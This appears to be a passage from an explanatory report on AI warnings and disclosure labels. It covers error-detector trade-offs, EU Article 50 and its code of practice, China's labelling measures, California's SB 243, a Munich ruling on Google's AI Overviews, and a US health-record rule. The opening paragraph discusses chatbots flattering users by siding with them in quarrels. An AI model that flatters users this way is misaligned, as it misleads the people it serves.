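A targeted flattery warning would also be difficult because a chatbot receives only one account of a quarrel and often cannot determine whether the user is in the wrong. Software could more realistically look for signs within the conversation, such as a reply that takes the user's side without considering the other person's. The warning could then read, "This reply considers only your account." That would be more personal than a banner and would point to what is missing, but no one has tested whether it would reduce the chatbot's influence.

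A detector that warns users about an AI's errors will itself make mistakes, and these matter more when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the detector flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers. Suppose also that a user who is right 60% of the time without the AI ignores its answer whenever a warning appears. The user's overall accuracy then depends on how often the detector also flags correct answers.

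| | Warns on 10% of right answers | Warns on 2% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total warnings | 135 | 59 |
| Share of warnings that are on wrong answers | 30% | 68% |
| Right answers if the user always follows the AI | 950 | 950 |
| Right answers if the user ignores the AI when warned | 936 | 966 |

With the less selective detector, a user who acts on the warnings does worse than one who ignores them, even though the detector catches four in five errors. A specialist who is right 80% of the time would benefit from the same warnings, getting 963 answers right.

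The detector also misses ten errors. If the system endorsed every answer it didn't warn about, it would endorse those ten, and users would have less reason to question them than if it had shown nothing. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse, so these endorsements could hurt even people who would have decided well alone. A cautious developer could endorse only the clearest cases and show neither message for doubtful ones.

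The right threshold for a warning depends on the users as well as the AI. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes sorting an AI's detailed signals into a few categories and setting the thresholds between them to account for users' biases. If users tend to overreact to warnings, a developer might reserve them for cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong than the user.

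## Disclosure rules in the European Union, China and California

A developer has to know where an AI system is likely to fail in order to limit warnings to those cases. Most disclosure laws require something simpler, a statement that AI is involved. The European Union, China and California all require one, but they differ in who must make it and what they exempt. A United States rule on health record software instead required test results.

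| Rule | What people see | What it tells them about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots | A notice that they are dealing with an AI | Nothing |
| EU, deepfakes | A label that the content is artificial or altered | The apparent recording is not a genuine one |
| EU, text on public affairs | A label, unless a person has reviewed the text | Probably nobody has checked it properly |
| China | A visible label, and on platforms a notice of confirmed, possible or suspected AI content | Nothing about whether the content is true |
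| California, companion chatbots | A notice that the chatbot is not human, with reminders for children | Nothing |
| US health records (2024 rule) | Test results and known limits, for clinicians who look them up | How accurate the tool was in tests |

### Who must tell people what in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text, which contains four duties:

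- Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers who make deepfakes, or who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose this.

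These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers of generators already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable marks, but that period ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

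The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avoiding over-reliance and helping people calibrate their trust among the purposes of the chatbot notice. Yet the notice only has to convey that the other party is not human. One of the Commission's examples, "You are interacting with an AI system", would be equally true whether the answer that followed was right or wrong.

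The guidelines are stricter about how providers give the notice. Mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions is not enough. Neither is "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), because many users would not understand it. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. It also warns that people stop noticing banners they see all the time. These measures make people more likely to notice and understand the message, but do not add any information about accuracy.

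### Deepfakes, and text that nobody has checked

The deepfake label is more informative because the AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. A viewer who sees the label therefore learns that an apparent recording of an event is no evidence that the event happened.

Many deepfakes will have no label, however. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which the Commission says can include making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. Platforms that only host the content have no labelling duty under the Act either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels. (The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists prominent marking among the measures very large platforms may take to reduce risks.) Viewers who assume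 an unlabelled video is genuine could therefore be wrong even if everyone obeys Article 50.

The main exception for text is human review. Publishers need no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's interpretation, reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling, approving the text after a quick look or having another AI review it does not count. If AI changes the substance after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

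This exception gives the label a meaning that it lacks on most platforms. If publishers follow the rule and label nothing else, "AI-generated" on an article about public affairs means that AI wrote or altered it and nobody reviewed it properly. Suppose publishers use AI for 100 such articles and review 80, and serious errors remain in 4 of the reviewed articles (5%) and 4 of the other 20 (20%). If all 100 carried the label, readers could learn only that 8% of labelled articles contain serious errors. If only the 20 unreviewed articles carried it, labelled articles would be four times as likely to contain serious errors as the other AI-assisted ones.

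Readers can use this signal only if they understand it, and the law does not require the label to mention the missing review. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take an unexplained label to mean full automation, which is encouraging because that is close to what the label means under EU law. But when newsrooms also label reviewed articles out of honesty, they weaken the signal. The absence of a label is not a sign of quality, because human-written text needs no label even if it is careless.

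### The EU's code of practice and its icons

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), providers who sign the code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool that detects them. Deployers who sign promise to place an icon or label where people will notice it immediately.

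The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way and may receive more requests for information.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an optional EU icon in three variants. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* lists these as a label for fully AI-generated content, a label for partially modified content and a basic marker to which publishers can add text. The label is graded by how much of the content AI made, which is a poor guide to whether the content is misleading. A fully generated diagram of the heart can be accurate, while a real photograph in which AI has replaced one face can ruin someone's reputation.

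### China's visible and embedded labels

Four Chinese government agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. The first is a notice or symbol in or around a text, a spoken notice or sound pattern in an audio file, or a mark on an image or on the opening frame of a video. The metadata label records that AI generated the content, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

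If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it after making clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

Platforms must check files for embedded labels and add their own notices, which express three levels of certainty. If the metadata shows that AI generated the content, the notice states this as a fact. Without such a record, if the user has declared AI use, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a record nor a declaration but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

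This scheme reflects the limits of detection better than a single label would. But it grades certainty about the content's origin, and a post known to be written by AI can still be true. The measures also have no exception like the EU's for text that an editor has checked, so sound health advice and an invented cure can carry the same notice. In the Chinese experiment with popular-science posts, a notice that the platform had detected AI lowered belief in true posts and raised it in false ones, although the experiment included only four false posts.

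### California's notice that a companion is not human

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificially generated and not human.

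Operators must also tell users they know to be children that they are talking to AI. During a continuing conversation, operators must by default remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, so a child who chats for two hours might never see a reminder. Operators also have to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and they must not offer one without a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

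SB 243 does not require operators to disclose how often the chatbot is wrong or that it tends to flatter users. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner with nearly the same message as the required notice had no measurable effect on trust. But participants had only one conversation, while SB 243 is largely about children and people in distress who may become attached to a chatbot over months. The experiment is therefore a reason not to expect the notice to calibrate trust, but it does not show that the notice fails to protect those users.

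### A German court on what users should know

In 2026, a court in Munich rejected the argument that people are responsible for checking AI answers because they already know that AI makes mistakes. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and dubious business practices. Google did not correct the claims after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

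The court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026 that forbids Google from repeating the claims, according to PPC Land. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) explains that the judges distinguished the summaries from ordinary search results. A search result shows or links to what someone else has published, but the judges considered a summary distinct content for which Google is directly responsible. Google maintains that the summaries reflect information that already exists on the web.

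Google also argued that users already knew that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly". *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court rejected this defence and found that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable.

This reasoning suggests that a general disclaimer would give a company little protection, because a notice that AI can make mistakes only repeats what Google said users already knew. Such a notice also does little for the victim of a false claim. Suppose 95% of the statements in such summaries are true and every reader knows this. A reader who knows nothing about a publisher except that a summary says it is known for scams will reasonably conclude that the claim is probably true. The publisher then loses a customer even though the reader's trust is perfectly calibrated on average.

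The finding that readers saw no sign of unreliability leaves open whether a specific warning would have made a difference, such as a note beside the claim that no source supports it. A company able to write that note could also omit the claim. The judgment is a preliminary decision by a regional court about harm to a business's reputation, and higher courts could disagree. It does not settle who is responsible when a user follows a wrong answer about something like a drug dose.

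### What labels are for besides calibration

A label may serve a purpose even if it does not calibrate trust. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, defends the EU's labels as part of a "right to know" whether AI has made or altered what people see, hear or read. On this view, people are entitled to the information whether or not it improves their decisions, just as shoppers may want to know where their clothes were made even if the country of origin does not affect the quality.

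Disclosure rules also aim to prevent impersonation. Someone who gets a call in a relative's voice asking for money needs to know whether it is the relative, not how often the voice is right. For a similar reason, the Commission expects AI agents, which can make bookings or negotiate contracts, to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. The machine-readable marks are meant to let platforms, researchers and authorities trace synthetic content. Readers can't see these marks, so the marks can't calibrate or lower their trust unless someone turns them into a visible label.

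Critics reply that visible labels have a drawback even when they are not meant to calibrate trust. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, conclude from the research that labelling news or political content as AI-generated tends to lower its credibility regardless of its quality. They add that a generic label can also undermine transparency by misleading readers about how much AI did.

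In one of the European Commission's examples, a meteorological institute must label an AI-generated storm warning that nobody has reviewed. If the label makes some people doubt an accurate warning, they could be hurt. But the institute can avoid the label by having a qualified person check the warning first, so the rule also gives it a reason to catch errors. The labelling requirement is harder to justify where review is too slow or expensive, and in China, where checking the text does not remove the duty to label it.

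### Proposals for richer labels

Helberger and colleagues propose telling people how AI was used, what data or sources the output draws on, and which editorial standards apply. If the aim is to give people more control, they also suggest options to filter out AI-generated content or choose how much of it to see. Readers seem to want more detail than a bare label provides when AI use is substantial, according to focus groups cited in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026).

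Researchers have tested some of these ideas in the experiments on headlines, news articles and chatbot answers. Explaining that AI had only polished a text removed the label's negative effect on both true and false headlines, and mentioning human review raised confidence in the news organisation. The best evidence of calibration is for links to good sources, which led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

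None of these experiments gave people a filter or tested a label that states the EU exception outright, such as "Written by AI and not checked by an editor". Publishers could already use that wording wherever it is true, and readers would then know why the label is there.

### Rules that require performance information

The US rule on health records is an example of a law that requires disclosure about reliability. The federal office for health information technology published it in January 2024, and it took effect at the start of 2025. It covered predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health record software, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers had to give clinicians access to 31 items of information about each tool, including its intended use, the patients or situations it was unsuitable for,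 how developers had tested it, and measures of its accuracy and fairness. If nobody had tested the tool on outside data, the software had to show that this information was missing.

The rule may no longer apply, because in December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

Such information can correct a mistaken belief about a tool, which the label "AI-generated" cannot do. If only 20 of every 100 sepsis alerts are right, a doctor who knows this will examine each patient before starting treatment. However, the doctor has to look the figure up, and it has the limits already described for any overall rate. The information may be most useful to hospitals choosing between tools, since they have time to compare test results.

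The EU similarly requires developers of high-risk AI systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions they give to the organisations that use it. The amendment of July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank's chatbot in the EU must already identify itself as AI, but the AI Act does not yet oblige the developer of the bank's credit-scoring program to tell the bank how accurate the program is.
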